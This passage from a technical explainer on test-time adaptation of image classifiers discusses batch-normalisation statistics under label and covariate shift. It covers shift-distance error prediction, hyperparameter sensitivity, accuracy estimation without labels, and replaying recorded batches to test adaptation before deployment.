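However, the median handles an uneven class mix worse than the mean does. In the two-class example with seven-eighths of the images negative, re-centring on the mean gives an error of 27.0%. Re-centring on the median raises the error to 37.5%, because half of the activations always lie above the median, so half the images are labelled positive when only one in eight is. The median also differs from the mean in any channel with a skewed distribution, even when no image is adversarial, and the network learned its weights using means.

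### Predicting error from the statistics

Operators rarely have labels for incoming images, but they do have the training statistics, and can measure how far the new ones have moved. Schneider and colleagues tested in 2020 whether this distance predicts a network's error. For one channel, with training mean μ_s and deviation σ_s, and test values μ_t and σ_t, the squared distance is

D² = (μ_t − μ_s)²/σ_s² + (σ_t/σ_s − 1)²

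Dividing by σ_s stops channels with large activations from dominating. The noisy sensor described earlier moved a channel from mean 2 and standard deviation 1 to mean 5 and standard deviation 2, so D² is 9 + 1 = 10.

They averaged the distance over the layers of a ResNet-50. For each family of corruptions, they fitted a straight line to the error on one of the benchmark's four extra corruptions at its five severities, then used the line to predict the error on the rest of the family. The table gives the average difference between predicted and actual error, in percentage points, for the unadapted model.

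| Family | Line fitted on | Miss on that corruption | Miss on the others | Predicted error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Speckle noise | 0.7 | 5.8 | 69.7% | 73.3% |
| Digital | Saturation | 0.6 | 7.0 | 52.0% | 54.4% |
| Blur | Gaussian blur | 3.2 | 11.0 | 54.5% | 64.9% |
| Weather | Spatter | 5.5 | 11.2 | 42.9% | 53.9% |

Schneider and colleagues summarise these results as a deviation of about 1–2 points within a single corruption and 5–15 points for other corruptions of the same category. Only the larger figure tests prediction, because the smaller one measures how well a line fits the same five points that determined it. For these other corruptions, the predicted average was too low in all four categories.

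The operator would also have to know which line to use, because a distance of 1.5 corresponds to an error of about 39% on the noise line and 56% on the blur line. The lines fail for small shifts. At a distance of zero they give errors between −0.7% and 6.4%, although this network misclassifies about 24% of ordinary ImageNet images. The distance is therefore better for detecting a change than for estimating accuracy.

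### The same distance from two causes

A large distance isn't enough to decide whether to adapt, because a label shift can produce exactly the same statistics as a covariate shift. In the two-class example, the training mean is 0 and the variance is 1 + 2² = 5. If the share of negative images rises to seven-eighths, the mean falls to −1.5 and the variance to 2.75.

Suppose instead that the classes stay balanced, but a new camera multiplies every activation by √(2.75/5) ≈ 0.74 and then subtracts 1.5. The mean and variance are again −1.5 and 2.75. The positive class is now centred almost exactly on the boundary at 0, so the unadapted model misclassifies about half of it.

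| Cause | Mean | Variance | D | Unadapted error | Error with test-batch statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | −1.5 | 2.75 | 0.72 | 2.3% | 27.0% |
| New camera | −1.5 | 2.75 | 0.72 | 25.5% | 2.3% |

Adapting is right in one case and wrong in the other, and no function of the channel's mean and variance can separate them.

A change in the class mix mostly moves late layers, so a large distance there with almost none in early layers suggests label shift. A large distance in early layers as well does not rule out label shift. Schneider and colleagues found large shifts in late layers on corrupted images too, so a stream with both corruption and label shift would look much like one with corruption alone.

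In Hybrid-TTN, Vianna and colleagues treat a similar distance as a sign that a channel should not be adapted. They can do this because they measure it on training images of a known class, where only the class has changed. An operator monitoring unlabelled images can't be sure that nothing else has changed.

### Choosing settings

In 2023, Zhao, Liu and colleagues used their benchmark, TTAB, to examine how researchers choose settings for adaptation methods. The choice greatly affects methods that retrain the network. On CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise, a poor combination of learning rate and number of steps lowered accuracy by up to 59.2% for Tent and 64.4% for SHOT. With a small learning rate, taking more steps per batch first raised SHOT's accuracy from 69.2% to 70.9%, then lowered it to 68.4%.

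Adaptation can fail over successive batches even when labels are available. In one experiment, the method took many steps on each batch, and the true labels were used to keep the version of the network that did best on that batch. Accuracy was higher on the first several batches and then dropped quickly, because a network tuned closely to one batch was a poor starting point for the next.

Plain test-batch normalisation has no learning rate and carries nothing over between batches, which is an advantage when nobody can check the settings. A blend of source and test statistics still needs a value for α or N, but the errors from a poor choice don't accumulate across batches.

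### Dependence on the base model

Zhao, Liu and colleagues also saved a ResNet-26 at many points during training and adapted each version. Versions that did better on corrupted images before adaptation also did better after it. SHOT lowered the accuracy of some of the weakest versions.

Networks trained with AugMix or the related technique PixMix were more accurate on CIFAR-10-C before adaptation but improved only slightly with it. When fully trained, they were still the most accurate after adaptation. Schneider and colleagues found in 2020 that an AugMix network gained as much as an ordinary one on ImageNet-C, so the size of the gain depends on the dataset as well as the network.

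The final layer also matters on its own. In another experiment, Zhao, Liu and colleagues kept well-trained feature layers and trained only the final classifier, on images with a very uneven class mix. They then tested the model on CIFAR-10-C with four class mixes.

| Class mix of the test images | Unadapted error | Error with test-batch statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the classifier's training mix | 12.6% | 7.9% |
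| As uneven, but with other common classes | 96.5% | 98.4% |
| Less uneven | 79.9% | 85.8% |
| Even | 76.1% | 80.7% |

Recomputing the BN statistics helped only when the class mix matched the one the classifier had learned. The classifier strongly favoured the classes that were common in its training data, and new statistics don't alter the final layer, so even a perfectly balanced batch can't be expected to help such a network. T3A, which adjusts only the final classifier, had the highest error on the matching mix (22.0%) but beat test-batch normalisation on the other three mixes.

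Published gains are thus a weak guide to what a particular network will gain, and the operator needs some way of measuring it.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

A later approach, *AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024), estimates accuracy from how consistent the predictions are. It classifies the same images several times with dropout switched on, so that random parts of the network are missing each time, and compares the answers. Frequent disagreement suggests frequent errors. A network that has collapsed onto one class would give the same answer every time, so *AETTA* raises the estimated error when the predictions are concentrated in a few classes. But correct predictions for a batch of trucks also fall into one class, so label shift can be mistaken for collapse.

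SAR's automatic reset protects against collapse during training, but a network can make many errors from one-sided statistics without triggering it.

A simpler check is to compare the adapted network's predictions with those of the unadapted one. If they differ on a share d of the images, the two accuracies can differ by at most d, because on the remaining images both networks are right or both are wrong. If they disagree on 2% of the images, adaptation can't have changed accuracy by more than two percentage points. If they disagree on 30%, the change could be much larger in either direction, and measuring it requires some labelled images.

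### Replaying real batches before deployment

An operator can find out whether adaptation helps a particular network on a given stream by recording real images and running the network on them with and without adaptation. The recording has to keep the images in their original order and batches, because shuffling them would remove the conditions under which the method fails.

Comparing the accuracy of the adapted and unadapted networks requires labels only for the images on which they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 800 of 10,000 recorded images, and the adapted network is right on 420 of these, the unadapted one on 300, and neither on 80. Adaptation then raises accuracy by (420 − 300)/10,000, or 1.2 percentage points. If the images were independent, the standard error of this gain would be √720/10,000, or about 0.3 points. Images in the same batch share their statistics, so the true uncertainty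 is larger, and the variation in gain between batches gives a better estimate of it.

An average over the recording can hide rare but damaging conditions. Vianna and colleagues set a useful example by varying the class mix and the corruption separately and reporting every result as a change from the unadapted model. These are their 2024 figures, in percentage points, for test-batch normalisation on CIFAR-10 with batches of 500.

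| Class mix | Clean | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly even | −1.9 | +1.9 | +6.0 | +11.5 | +16.7 | +24.8 |
| Uneven | −10.0 | −7.0 | −3.1 | +1.5 | +6.7 | +16.6 |
| Very uneven | −22.4 | −18.6 | −15.0 | −11.5 | −3.4 | +6.5 |
| One class | −75.1 | −70.2 | −65.5 | −60.5 | −53.7 | −42.2 |

The more uneven the classes, the more severe the corruption must be before adaptation helps. Whether it helps overall depends on how often each condition occurs. If 80% of batches are clean and 20% have severity 4, adapting on every batch gains 1.8 points with nearly even classes and loses 6.7 with uneven ones.

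A replay can also help find the cause of lost accuracy. If adaptation does badly in the recorded order but well after shuffling, the order of the classes is probably the cause, and a running average or a balanced memory may help. If it does badly in both, the overall class mix or the kind of shift is a more likely cause. Replaying the recording with smaller batches shows how the method will perform in quiet hours, and placing some images in several batches shows how often their predicted labels change. Measuring accuracy separately for each class is also useful, because an uneven batch reduces accuracy most for its most common class.

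The recording covers only past conditions, so the comparison is worth continuing after launch. Based on the timings above, running the unadapted model alongside the adapted one would add 0.23 seconds per 500 images. If the two suddenly disagree more often, either the images or the class mix has changed, and labelling a few dozen of the disputed images can show which version is doing better. If the unadapted model is doing better, the operator can return to the training statistics immediately, provided the software has kept an unaltered copy of them.
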